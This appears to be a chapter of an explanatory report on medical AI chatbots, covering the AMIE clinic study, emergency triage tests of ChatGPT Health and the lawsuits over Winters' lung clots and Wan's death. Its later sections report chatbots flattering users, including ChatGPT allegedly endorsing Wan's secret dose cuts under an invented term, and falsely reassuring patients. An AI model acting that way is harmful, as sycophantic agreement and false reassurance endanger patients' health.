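Participants in the Oxford trial often missed the correct diagnosis even when the chatbot had mentioned it. A study of clinic patients in Boston removed many of the possible causes of this by having the chatbot lead the interview while one doctor watched live and another received the result. Google announced the study's publication in *The Lancet* in October 2026 (Schaekermann, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*, 2026).

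### A chatbot before the appointment

The chatbot was AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), which Google built on its general-purpose Gemini 2.5 models. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 patients of a primary care practice at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center who talked to it between April and November 2025. Each had booked a prompt appointment about a single complaint and used AMIE up to five days beforehand. Two missed their appointments, so the analysis covers 98.

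Google gave the models instructions for running an interview but no extra medical training. AMIE kept a running list of possible diagnoses and missing facts, and used it to choose its next question. Before suggesting any diagnosis, it summarised what the patient had told it and invited corrections. Both steps address problems seen in the Oxford trial, where people left out important symptoms and GPT-4o never asked how the headache had started.

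A doctor followed every conversation through screen sharing and could stop it if the patient was in danger or distress, if the advice might cause harm, or if the patient wanted to end it. Afterwards the same doctor talked to the patient and corrected any errors. The doctor who saw the patient at the clinic received the transcript and AMIE's list of possible diagnoses in advance.

The supervisors never had to stop a conversation, but with only a hundred conversations, the true rate of necessary stops could still be as high as about 3%. In a March 2026 version of the paper, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues count three conversations in which a supervisor added or corrected something. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another explained when to seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE after it described a past operation as upcoming. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots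 could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* gives higher figures from the *Lancet* version, with one hallucination (an invented statement) and five conversations in which a supervisor added clinical information, which nobody would have done for a patient at home.

The study also couldn't test whether AMIE would recognise an emergency, because clinic staff had already decided that none of the patients needed emergency care. Patients needed a laptop or desktop computer to take part, and the researchers excluded pregnant women and anyone whose complaint concerned mental health. A woman whose appointment was for anxiety would have been excluded, even if a physical illness was causing her symptoms.

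### How often AMIE had the right diagnosis

Eight weeks after each appointment, three doctors who hadn't seen AMIE's suggestions read the patient's record, including later test results and specialists' notes, and settled on the most reasonable final diagnosis. Two of them then compared that diagnosis with AMIE's list and counted a suggestion as correct if it matched exactly or very closely.

AMIE's first suggestion was correct for 55 of the 98 patients (56%). The right diagnosis was among its first three suggestions for 73 patients (75%) and among its first seven for 88 (90%). With so few patients, the 56% could be about ten percentage points too high or too low by chance.

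Tests had established only 46 of these final diagnoses, although Hits Radio calls them "confirmed". The other 52 rested on a doctor's judgement, which is normal for complaints that clear up before anyone needs to investigate. This is a problem for the study because the patient's doctor could read AMIE's list before making that judgement. If the list influenced the doctor, AMIE was being scored partly against its own suggestions. AMIE was somewhat more accurate in the cases without a test, but the difference wasn't statistically significant and those cases may have been easier.

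### What "top 5" or "top 10" means for a patient

Researchers call such results top-1, top-3 and top-7 accuracy. Top-3 accuracy, for example, is the share of patients whose actual diagnosis is among the first three suggestions. Adding more suggestions can raise this figure but never lower it, even if the added ones are wrong.

Subtracting AMIE's results from one another gives a better idea of what each suggestion was worth.

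| Place on AMIE's list | Patients whose diagnosis was there | Chance that any one suggestion was right |
|---|---|---|
| First | 55 | 56% |
| Second or third | 18 | about 9% |
| Fourth to seventh | 15 | about 4% |
| Not in the first seven | 10 | – |

The last column assumes that every list had seven suggestions. If some were shorter, the chances in the lower rows were slightly better.

For a patient with one illness, at least six of seven suggestions are wrong. Someone who always pursued AMIE's first suggestion would have been right 56% of the time, compared with about 13% for someone who chose among the seven at random. Few people choose at random, but a patient may well choose the disease that frightens her most, or the one whose listed symptoms sound most like hers.

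A doctor can often rule out several conditions on a list of seven with a few questions and a short examination. For a patient who can't do this, each wrong suggestion means an appointment or a week of worry. A dangerous illness ranked fifth for likelihood may also need a test before a harmless one ranked first, but top-5 accuracy doesn't measure how dangerous each illness is.

As a conversation went on, the probabilities AMIE assigned to its diagnoses suggested growing confidence. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues found no link between that confidence and being right, so it wouldn't have helped patients choose between diagnoses. They note that doctors' confidence isn't linked to being right either.

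Top-5 accuracy also doesn't show how likely someone is to have a disease that the chatbot lists, which is what Tesoriere needed to know. It measures how often the chatbot lists a disease for people who have it. In the earlier example of 403 unsteady and tired women, three had HSP. A chatbot that put HSP fifth on every list would have a top-5 accuracy of 100% for HSP, but the suggestion would be wrong for 400 of the women.

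### What doctors and patients thought of it

The clinic's doctors returned 60 surveys. In 16, the doctor hadn't had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary before the visit. In 33 of the other 44, the doctor found it helpful for preparing, and in 25 of the 44, the doctor thought it might have changed what they did. These 44 surveys cover fewer than half of the visits, and doctors who found the transcript useless may have been less likely to fill one in. One doctor rated a conversation "somewhat harmful" because, according to Hits Radio, AMIE had listed a possible cancer and made the patient anxious.

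In interviews, doctors compared the transcripts to the work of a third-year medical student. They said patients arrived with their thoughts in order, so doctors could spend the visit checking the patient's account instead of collecting it. That would be valuable in a ten-minute GP appointment, particularly for someone with years of scattered symptoms.

Most patients rated the conversations favourably, and their attitudes to AI improved afterwards. But fewer than half thought that AMIE would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest and trustworthy. The doctors rated AMIE's empathy and its handling of patients' concerns more highly than the patients did.

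Google's headline about improving relationships between patients and doctors is based largely on such interviews. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) points out that the study had no comparison group and that Google's parent company paid for it. Without comparing these patients with others who had an ordinary appointment, or who filled in a good questionnaire first, nobody can tell how much AMIE improved the visits.

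### Emergency records and published cases

Another study from Beth Israel, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with doctors more directly. It tested o1-preview, a model OpenAI released in 2024 that works through a problem in steps before answering, on the records of 76 real emergency patients. The researchers graded its diagnoses at three points between triage and admission to hospital, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). Other doctors judged the answers without knowing whether a person or the model had written them.

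At triage, the model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67.1% of cases, compared with 50.0% to 55.3% for senior doctors, according to the medical reference service epocrates. That is 51 of 76 patients for the model and 42 for the best doctor. The nine-patient lead is substantial, but its true size is uncertain because the sample is small.

The lead was largest at triage, when the record contained the least information, so a language model evidently doesn't need a long record to do well. But even a short triage record depends on a nurse who has asked the questions, taken the pulse and blood pressure, and picked out what seemed important. In the Oxford trial, participants had to pick out the important details themselves.

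The press release said that AI had outperformed doctors in emergency room decisions. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, calls this too optimistic. The model gave a second opinion from text and didn't have to manage a patient in real time. The doctors in the comparison also worked from text, without seeing or touching the patient, so the test left out some of their skills.

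Parsons reports in *Dr. ChatGPT is getting remarkably good at diagnosing health problems* that the same model scored 78% on difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Some published cases may have been in the model's training data, so the hospital's own records are the more convincing test.

A German AI system called MIRA had to gather information for itself by ordering tests and questioning a second AI system that played the patient. It also chose treatments from over 85,000 options. 冯 (2026), *堪比内科医生，科学家开发医疗AI模型管理患者*, a Chinese news report on two papers in *Nature*, says that Jakob Kather and colleagues at Heidelberg University Hospital tested MIRA on more than 500 emergency cases. It reached the right diagnosis in 87.8% of cases, compared with 78.1% for a group of doctors.

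The cases covered only eight diagnoses, so the result provides little evidence about unusual diseases. The simulated patient also answered from the hospital record, and the Oxford researchers had found that simulated patients get much better results than real people do. MIRA's score is therefore good evidence that an AI system can choose useful questions and tests, but weaker evidence that it could get the same answers from a frightened person in A&E.

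Doctors can also fail to get the full benefit of a chatbot's answers, despite having far more training than the Oxford participants. Parsons describes a 2024 study of complex cases in which ChatGPT alone did better than doctors who were allowed to use it.

### Are doctors still better at weighing treatments?

Parsons, a doctor at the University of Virginia who studies how his colleagues make decisions, argues that they are. He cites a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 1,643 men with early prostate cancer to monitoring, surgery or radiotherapy. After 15 years, fewer than 3 in 100 had died of it, with no significant difference between the groups, but the cancer was about twice as likely to spread under monitoring. Parsons imagines two 68-year-old men with the same slow-growing prostate cancer. One is otherwise healthy and can't bear to leave a cancer in his body, so he chooses treatment.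 The other has advanced heart failure, which is a greater threat to him than the tumour, so he chooses monitoring.

Both decisions are sensible, and a chatbot that knew only the biopsy result couldn't have recommended the right one to each man. But a patient can tell a chatbot about his heart failure or his dread of waiting. The example shows that good advice depends on knowing the patient, but not that a chatbot with the same knowledge would give worse advice. Parsons cites no experiment in which doctors weighed treatments better than AI.

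Newer experiments have had mixed results. The second *Nature* paper compared an earlier version of AMIE with 21 GPs on 100 simulated cases, each of which ran over several visits. Omnicuris, a medical education site, lists the paper as Liévin and colleagues' *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*. AMIE matched the GPs' overall reasoning about management, and its treatments and tests were more precise and closer to the guidelines. Michigan Public reports that o1-preview matched and often outperformed doctors at decisions about care.

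Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast imaging specialist in Barcelona, accepts in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to presentation of two new medical AI models* that the best systems can now equal or surpass doctors at specific tasks, including prescribing and follow-up. But following a guideline is one of the easier things to score. Google designed AMIE to follow guidelines in its advice, and the researchers wrote the cases to reflect British guidelines. For the men with prostate cancer, the guideline allows both options, so it can't be used to judge which is better.

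The best test with real patients took place at the Boston clinic. Assessors compared AMIE's plans for tests, treatment and follow-up with those of the clinic's doctors, without being told which was which. They found no significant difference in the plans' appropriateness or safety, or in the quality of the lists of diagnoses. The doctors' plans were significantly more practical and cost-effective.

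The comparison was uneven because the doctors could examine the patient, read the medical record and consult AMIE's list, while AMIE had only the chat. The assessors could also often tell AMIE's plans from the doctors'. They guessed who wrote the plan in 84% of cases, and about 70% of those guesses were right, which is 59% of all cases.

There is no longer good evidence that doctors are generally better at choosing treatments, but their plans still seem to suit real patients and clinics better. When a patient has no diagnosis, much of the decision is which test to do first and whether to wait. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues suggest that AMIE kept more possibilities open because it had less information about the patient, and that this led to more expensive investigations. A patient who takes a long list of possible diagnoses from ChatGPT to her GP may create the same problem.

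In a simulation, Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO was more accurate than generalist doctors and chose tests with a lower estimated cost, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026). Outside a simulation, patients may also have to wait for a test and take a day off work to have it.

### Rare diseases

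These results don't show how often a chatbot would find HSP. At the usual estimates of 1 to 5 cases per 100,000 people, at most about two of the Boston practice's roughly 40,000 patients would have HSP, and the chance that any of the 98 participants had it is below 1 in 200.

The journal cases come closer, since medical journals tend to publish unusual illnesses. But a published case has a known answer and usually a full set of test results, and its reader knows the answer is probably unusual. A model that suggests rare diseases first will do well on such cases but badly on ordinary patients who are tired and unsteady, most of whom have a common illness.

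One study, *AI-Powered Neurogenetics*, did include HSP. It tested three versions of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o) and Google's Gemini on 90 questions about six inherited disorders of the nerves and muscles, including Huntington disease, Becker muscular dystrophy and two forms of HSP, types 4 and 7. The questions covered diagnosis, inheritance, the risk to relatives, genetic testing and care.

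The ChatGPT versions did better than Gemini, but all the chatbots had significant gaps in diagnostic accuracy and hallucinated worryingly often. The researchers concluded that such tools could help doctors assess these patients only under close supervision by neurologists and geneticists.

Errors about inheritance could be particularly harmful. Type 4 is usually dominant, so a patient's children are at high risk, while type 7 is usually recessive, so the risk is mainly to brothers and sisters. A chatbot that confused the two could alarm one family and falsely reassure another, and neither could easily notice the mistake.

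Tesoriere may well have used GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's standard model when she came out of hospital in July 2025. The finding that it made serious errors about inherited nerve diseases is compatible with her story. Recognising that symptoms resemble HSP is easier than answering detailed questions about its genetics, and a model that often makes mistakes will still give some people the right answer.

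Newer models probably know more about these disorders, but measuring how useful they are to patients would take a different test. Researchers could give a chatbot the descriptions that people with confirmed HSP wrote before their diagnosis, mixed with those of many people who had similar symptoms but turned out to have something else. They could then count how often the chatbot suggested HSP to each group. A GP could use the figure for people without HSP to judge how seriously to take a patient who arrives with the suggestion.

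### From the clinic to a person at home

The difference between the clinic and the home comes mostly from how the conversation goes and what happens afterwards. Medical knowledge can't account for much of it, because AMIE ran on the same family of models that Google offers to the public.

The user usually leads a conversation with ChatGPT. She decides which symptoms to mention and may stop after the first plausible answer, whereas AMIE completed an interview before suggesting anything. The patients in Boston also knew that a doctor was watching. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues think this probably made them less likely to press their own theories on the chatbot with evidence from the internet, which can change a model's answers. That restraint is absent when someone who has spent years looking for an explanation uses a chatbot alone.

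Every patient in the study also had an appointment within days, so a doctor could still have found anything AMIE missed and soon reassured anyone it had frightened with a wrong suggestion. For a person at home, the chatbot's answer may determine whether she sees a doctor at all, so an error that would have been harmless in the Boston study could delay her treatment by months.

The *Lancet* paper, as quoted by Hits Radio, concludes that the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management". Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of the Royal College of GPs, told the station that the study can't show how safe the approach would be without such close supervision. She wants larger, independent studies that compare it with current care and measure whether patients end up healthier. The Oxford Internet Institute, where the Oxford trial's lead author works, also calls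 for tests with diverse, real users before the public relies on these systems.

Tesoriere's use of ChatGPT falls between the two settings. No doctor watched the conversation, but, as in Boston, a doctor judged the result before Tesoriere acted on it.

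## Emergencies ChatGPT missed and the lawsuits against OpenAI

The Boston study did not establish whether a chatbot would recognise an emergency. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's product for medical questions, advises people with emergencies to go to hospital. ChatGPT Health did not do so in about half of its responses to emergencies.

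The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026 and got a lot of press coverage, some of it inaccurate. Later that year, ChatGPT's medical advice led to lawsuits in California involving a man who nearly died of blood clots in his lungs and a woman with epilepsy who died.

### How the test worked

The researchers, most of them at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York, wrote 60 vignettes, two for each of 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine. One version gave only the patient's symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as blood results, pulse and blood pressure.

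Three doctors on the research team independently used published guidelines to decide how urgently the patient in each vignette needed care. The options were monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department immediately. The doctors agreed closely. They settled on one right answer for half of the vignettes and accepted either of two neighbouring levels of urgency for the other half.

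The researchers gave ChatGPT Health 16 variants of each vignette, each in a new conversation. They varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient had trouble getting care because of insurance, transport or work, and whether the patient passed on somebody else's opinion, such as a friend who "said it's nothing serious". They collected the 960 responses from 9 to 11 January 2026, days after OpenAI launched the product.

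### Half of the emergencies, not half of the advice

The table shows the results for the 30 vignettes with one right answer.

| Right level of care | Responses | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 45 (35%) |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 119 (93%) |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 123 (77%) |
| Emergency department now | 64 | 31 (48%) |

ChatGPT Health under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses, or 52%, but those 64 made up only 7% of the whole test. Medical Brief, a South African news site for doctors, wrongly reported that it had under-triaged "more than half of the cases presented to it". It chose the right level in about two thirds of the responses in the table. For the vignettes with two acceptable answers, 96% of its responses were within the range the doctors had set. Overall, about 81% of its advice on urgency was acceptable.

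The accurate version is still worrying, because a wrong answer does the most damage in an emergency. But the 64 responses covered only two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis. The study used two versions of each and repeated each version 16 times with small changes. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and the ketoacidosis in five of 32, so the 52% mostly reflects its responses to one fictional man with asthma.

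He is 36 and has used his rescue inhaler four times without relief. In the version with measurements, his blood contains slightly too much carbon dioxide. People having an asthma attack breathe fast, which normally lowers their carbon dioxide, so a raised level can mean they are tiring and may soon be unable to breathe well enough. ChatGPT Health called this "an early sign you're not ventilating well", but in 13 of 16 responses it still recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, partly because he could speak in full sentences.

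In diabetic ketoacidosis, a shortage of insulin makes the blood acidic. Doctors treat it in hospital because it can quickly become fatal. ChatGPT Health always told the patient to go to the emergency department when it had only his symptoms. All five of its errors came when it also had laboratory results, which showed a mild case. It apparently advised waiting because the case was mild, though even mild ketoacidosis needs urgent treatment.

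Ramaswamy and colleagues separately tested ChatGPT Health on stroke, meningitis, severe allergic reactions and tears in the body's main artery. None of its 128 responses under-triaged the emergency. If the researchers had included these responses in the main result, the under-triage rate for emergencies would have been 17% instead of 52%. ChatGPT Health seems to recognise textbook emergencies but have more trouble when the danger depends on how an illness is likely to develop over the next few hours.

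ChatGPT Health's most common error was sending patients to a doctor unnecessarily, which it did in 65% of the responses about patients who could safely have stayed at home. Test results, which most people at home don't have, helped a lot. A young man with a sore throat got the correct advice every time when the vignette included a negative test for a bacterial infection, but in 13 of 16 responses without the test, ChatGPT Health told him to see a doctor within two days.

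Changing the patient's sex or race made no significant difference. This is mildly reassuring, since some models gave women less urgent advice in other experiments, but these results were too uncertain to rule out a difference that mattered.

The researchers also checked whether a banner with a link to an American crisis line appeared when a patient described suicidal thoughts. It never appeared for ten of the 14 vignettes, and a user couldn't have predicted when it would. For one patient, it appeared in all 16 responses based on his symptoms alone but in none of the 16 that added normal blood results, which have no bearing on how much danger he was in.

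### Did the format cause the failures?

OpenAI told journalists that it welcomed independent research, but that the study didn't reflect how people normally use ChatGPT Health and that it was continually improving the model. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) makes the objection about normal use in more detail. The prompt in the *Nature Medicine* test required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters using only the information in the message, even if it would normally have asked a question first.

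In their first experiment, they gave five other models an asthma scenario 25 times with lettered answer options and 25 times without them. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the letter for the emergency department, but it recommended emergency care every time in its own words. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was right four times with the options and 25 times without them, and Gemini 3 Flash was right six times with them and 25 times without. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

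The result reversed when Fraile Navarro and colleagues turned to the 60 original vignettes, which weakens what looked like strong evidence that the letters caused the failures. An AI model had also helped write the earlier scenario. The researchers ran six models on the original wording and on versions that kept the same facts but sounded more like a patient. The table shows how often the models under-triaged the asthma attack and the ketoacidosis.

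| Wording of the vignette | Answer as a letter | Answer in the model's own words |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17% | 35% |
| Patient's | 21% | 50% |

The models now scored worse when they could write freely, partly because of how their answers were scored. Two other AI models had to assign each answer to one of the four levels, which include "within 24–48 hours" and "emergency department now" but nothing for later the same day. Many answers included advice to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if a blood sugar reading was high or breathing got worse. The scoring models put that advice in the 24–48 hour level, so it counted as under-triage. A doctor who reviewed two of these answers thought they were safe.

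Across all the vignettes, 60% of the written answers depended on something the patient still had to check or report, and 37% included a direct question. The test ended each conversation there, but a patient at home could reply and the advice could change, as it might have for the Oxford participant whose headache had started suddenly. However, a patient told to go to hospital "if" something happens also has to judge correctly whether it has happened.

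The criticism shows that 52% is not a reliable estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in ordinary use, but it doesn't show that the product was safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't test ChatGPT Health because OpenAI didn't offer it in their region, but their results include some evidence against it. With the original wording and letters, the six models they tested sent the asthma patient with measurements to the emergency department in all 12 attempts. ChatGPT Health gave the wrong answer to the identical prompt, and to 13 of the 16 variants overall. The format can't explain this failure, because the other models avoided it in the same format. ChatGPT Health ran on a version of GPT-5-mini, a smaller model than most of the others, which may be part of the explanation.

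Doctors also disagree somewhat about the right answer for the asthma patient. Three thought he had to go to the emergency department, but the doctor who reviewed the models' answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't. That doctor's view is reasonable for the version that gives only symptoms, but harder to defend for the one in which the patient also has a raised carbon dioxide level, which British asthma guidelines treat as a sign of a near-fatal attack.

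### Newer models

No retest of ChatGPT Health has settled whether it has improved. The closest evidence is *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which tested other chatbots on lung and breathing problems. Of 50 high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged four, Gemini 3.5 Flash under-triaged eight and xAI's Grok 4.1 under-triaged 11. ChatGPT-5.5's 8% is far below ChatGPT Health's 52%, but the two tests used different cases and scoring. With only 50 cases, ChatGPT-5.5's true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 19%.

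ChatGPT-5.5 also mentioned all the important warning signs in 44 of the 50 cases. It overestimated urgency about as often as it underestimated it, so it didn't get its low rate simply by telling everyone to go to hospital.

Even a low error rate would leave some people with a wrong answer, and they may have no way to tell. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested chatbots on psychiatric emergencies and had them rate their confidence in each answer. The chatbots judged 23 emergencies to be less urgent than they were, and gave a high confidence rating every time. They also gave high ratings to nearly 96% of all their answers, so the rating was almost useless as a warning.

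### Warren Tierney's trouble swallowing

Warren Tierney, a 37-year-old father of two from Killarney in Ireland, told newspapers in August 2025 that he had asked ChatGPT about difficulty swallowing earlier that year. By his account, it reassured him for months that cancer was highly unlikely. Doctors then found advanced oesophageal cancer. Tierney said the chatbot had probably delayed him from getting proper medical attention, but he also took responsibility for relying on it.

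Tierney was probably using GPT-4o, the standard model in ChatGPT until August 2025. If it said that cancer was highly unlikely, it was right about the base rate, since oesophageal cancer is very rare at 37. But that didn't mean he could wait. English guidelines tell GPs to arrange an urgent camera examination for anyone of any age who has difficulty swallowing, because the symptom is unusual and the disease is deadly. A doctor could have told him that he almost certainly didn't have cancer and still sent him for the examination within two weeks.

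It is uncertain how much the delay harmed him. Food usually starts to stick only when a tumour has already narrowed the oesophagus, so many patients have advanced cancer by the time they notice symptoms. An earlier examination might have found the cancer at a more treatable stage, or it might have found much the same disease a few months sooner, in which case he could still have started treatment earlier.

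Tierney's account comes from press interviews, not from a lawsuit. OpenAI's service terms said ChatGPT was not intended to diagnose or treat any health condition. Users can easily forget such a warning during a long conversation in which the chatbot appears to be diagnosing or treating them.

### Scott Winters and the clots in his lungs

Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 22 July 2026. He says GPT-4o's advice delayed his treatment for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot lodged in the arteries of the lungs. Tech Justice Law, one of the organisations representing him, says in its press release *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care* that he had clots in both lungs and nearly died.

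Quartz (2026) reports that Winters had spent months asking ChatGPT about dizziness and unstable blood pressure. He alleges that it repeatedly dismissed his concerns and told him to stay home and rest in a recliner. It allegedly told him the problem would be serious enough for professional attention only after another eight to ten episodes.

If ChatGPT gave that last piece of advice, it is hard to defend. Most causes of dizziness are harmless, but no medical rule makes it safe to wait for eight more episodes. A doctor would have measured his blood pressure lying down and standing up, checked his pulse and oxygen level, and asked about breathlessness, chest pain and swelling in one leg. If these suggested a clot, a blood test and a scan could have confirmed it, and doctors would have started drugs to stop it growing.

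ChatGPT had given better advice to Aten, the man in OpenAI's success story, when it listed a lung clot among the possible causes of his reddish sputum. But coughing up reddish sputum points much more clearly to the lungs than dizziness does, so Winters's case would have been harder for a doctor too.

A court would find it harder to establish when the clots formed. If they caused his symptoms from the start, the months of reassurance delayed their treatment. If the dizziness had another cause and the clots came later, a doctor might have found nothing in his lungs at an early appointment. Medical records and the dates of his messages may help to establish the timing. Long periods of sitting still also make clots more likely, so following the advice to rest could have contributed to the illness.

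In the press release, Winters's lawyers interpret the conversations as "manipulative and coercive" and say that ChatGPT used his faith against him. Chatbots readily adopt the language of the person they are talking to, so ChatGPT could well have given a pastor advice in religious terms without any intent to exploit his beliefs. The religious language might still have made him trust the advice more.

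Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) lists as defendants several OpenAI companies, Altman, and ten employees and ten investors whom it doesn't identify. Winters wants a jury trial. His allegations are so far unproven, and his lawyers chose which parts of months of conversation to include.

OpenAI may defend itself as it did in an earlier lawsuit, brought by the family of Sam, a young man who died of an accidental overdose. According to Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*, a spokesperson said that Sam had used an earlier version of ChatGPT that was no longer available, and that ChatGPT was not a substitute for medical care. OpenAI could say the same about Winters, since it retired GPT-4o in February 2026. The model's retirement matters to people deciding whether to trust ChatGPT now, but it doesn't settle whether OpenAI is responsible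 for what the older model told Winters.

### Bowen Wan and her epilepsy drug

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, had had epilepsy since she was young. Medication controlled it until around 2021, when she began having seizures almost every day. She went on disability leave from Amazon and mostly stayed home, afraid of having a seizure in public. *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she started using ChatGPT in 2023 and by 2025 was exchanging more than 1,500 messages a week with it. She wrote to it in Chinese and told it she saw it as a friend.

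At first Wan wanted a lower dose of an antidepressant, and ChatGPT helped her write to her doctor to ask for one. Then she asked whether they could cut the pills themselves without telling the doctor. "Yes, you can absolutely do that," it replied. It called this a common form of "self-initiated dosage adjustment" that some doctors tacitly allowed, particularly for patients as "cognitively sensitive" as she was. Several medical professionals told The New York Times that they had never heard the term.

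Amazon laid her off in late 2025, and she was desperate to find another job. The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026), a reprint of The New York Times' report, says ChatGPT also helped her reduce her anti-seizure drug and reassured her about warning signs. Doctors said the plan was unsafe and could trigger seizures. In early February 2026, she was arguing with her father on the phone when the line went silent.

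Wan's reported cause of death is sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, the term doctors use when someone with epilepsy dies suddenly and they can find no other cause. It often follows a seizure, but the seizure is not always witnessed, so Harrison Dupré's statement that Wan died of a seizure is more definite than the diagnosis.

A doctor would have treated the two drugs very differently. People can often reduce an antidepressant gradually with medical supervision. Specialists may also withdraw an epilepsy drug from someone who has had no seizures for years, but Wan was having them almost daily. That is a reason to add or change a drug, usually while continuing the old one, or to see whether surgery could help. If side effects were interfering with her thinking, a specialist could have looked for a drug she tolerated better. Slow speech or bad sleep during a change of medication would also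 have been a reason to call the doctor.

Her parents sued OpenAI and Altman in a California state court on 27 October 2026. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, they allege that ChatGPT was effectively practising medicine without a licence when it designed the plan for reducing her dose. The messages are the strongest part of their case because a plan that sets one patient's changing doses of a particular drug is much closer to treatment than the general information on a medical website.

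It will be harder to prove that the plan killed her. Sudden death affects about one in 1,000 adults with epilepsy each year, and frequent convulsive seizures raise the risk considerably. If Wan's daily seizures were of that kind, she was already in danger while taking the full dose. Stopping the drug would have increased the danger, but she might have died even if she had kept taking it. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) noted the day after the filing that no court had yet tested the claim that reducing the drug contributed to her death. California civil cases often take two years or more to reach trial, so neither this suit nor Winters's is likely to produce a verdict soon.

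The defence that the model no longer exists applies less well to this case. Wan used ChatGPT for about three years, during which OpenAI replaced its standard model several times. If she reduced the epilepsy drug after losing her job, she did so when GPT-5 models were already standard, although paying users could still choose GPT-4o. The suit may therefore concern models much closer to the ones people use today.

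The *Nature Medicine* test can't show how often ChatGPT gives advice like this, because each response came from a new conversation with an invented patient who wanted to know how soon to get care. Wan, by contrast, had a long history with ChatGPT, wanted to stop taking a drug, and tended to ask again.

### When a chatbot agrees with its user

Sycophancy is AI researchers' term for a model's tendency to agree with its user. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. People often prefer answers that support what they already think, so this training rewards agreement as well as accuracy.

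In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. One user reported that the model had praised a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI said that adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training had weakened other signals that kept the flattery in check.

A chatbot's tendency to agree with its users can produce both rescues and disasters. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 people suspect they have a serious illness and ten of them are right. A chatbot that agrees with 90% of people, whether or not they are right, will agree with nine of the ten who are ill and 81 of the 90 who aren't. Those nine can truthfully say that it backed them when their doctors wouldn't. But only 10% of the people it agreed with are ill, the same proportion as in the whole group, so its agreement is no evidence of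 illness.

Suppose another 100 people hope their symptoms are harmless, and ten of them are wrong. The same chatbot will reassure nine of those ten. Its agreement would be useful only if it agreed less often with people who were wrong, and a person can't tell from a single conversation whether it does.

The *Nature Medicine* test is some evidence that ChatGPT Health's advice depends on how a patient presents a problem. In the vignettes with two acceptable answers, the recommendation changed in 13.3% of responses when a friend's or relative's opinion was added, compared with 3.3% without one. According to the study's abstract, most of the changes were towards less urgent care, but the majority was narrow, at 21 of 40. Of the 32 changes with an added opinion, 30 stayed within the range the doctors accepted. When there was only one right answer, other people's opinions had no significant effect.

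That is modest evidence about agreement, because a friend's opinion may differ from the patient's own wish, and a sensible doctor might also consider what a relative had noticed. The test didn't include a patient who pushed back after an answer she disliked.

Danielle Bitterman, the researcher who commented on the Oxford trial, and her colleagues published a more direct test in 2025. They asked five models to write messages telling people to avoid a drug and take a safer one instead, when both names referred to the same drug, such as Tylenol and acetaminophen (paracetamol). The models could match the names correctly, so they could have identified the request as illogical. The GPT models still wrote the message every time, and the most resistant model, a version of Llama, wrote it in 42% of cases.

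When the researchers told GPT models that they could refuse and asked them to recall the facts about the drugs first, the models refused most of the requests. Sycophancy is therefore not simply a lack of medical knowledge, and developers can reduce it. But the models in that study date from 2024 or earlier, and writing a misleading message on request is different from telling a frightened patient that she is well.

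ChatGPT's tendency to agree with users fits Wan's case best. She asked whether she could do something, and ChatGPT said yes, invented a respectable name for it and told her why she in particular was suited to it. The same tendency may explain what happened to Tierney, if his questions showed he hoped it wasn't cancer. The Oxford participants who asked whether a symptom could be due to stress invited the same sort of answer.

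Flattery doesn't explain Winters's account well. According to Quartz, he says ChatGPT dismissed his concerns, which means it disagreed with him. It may have been repeating its own earlier reassurance, or making the kind of mistake ChatGPT Health made about the man with asthma, who had not said he wanted to stay at home. A chatbot that didn't flatter users could still miss both illnesses.

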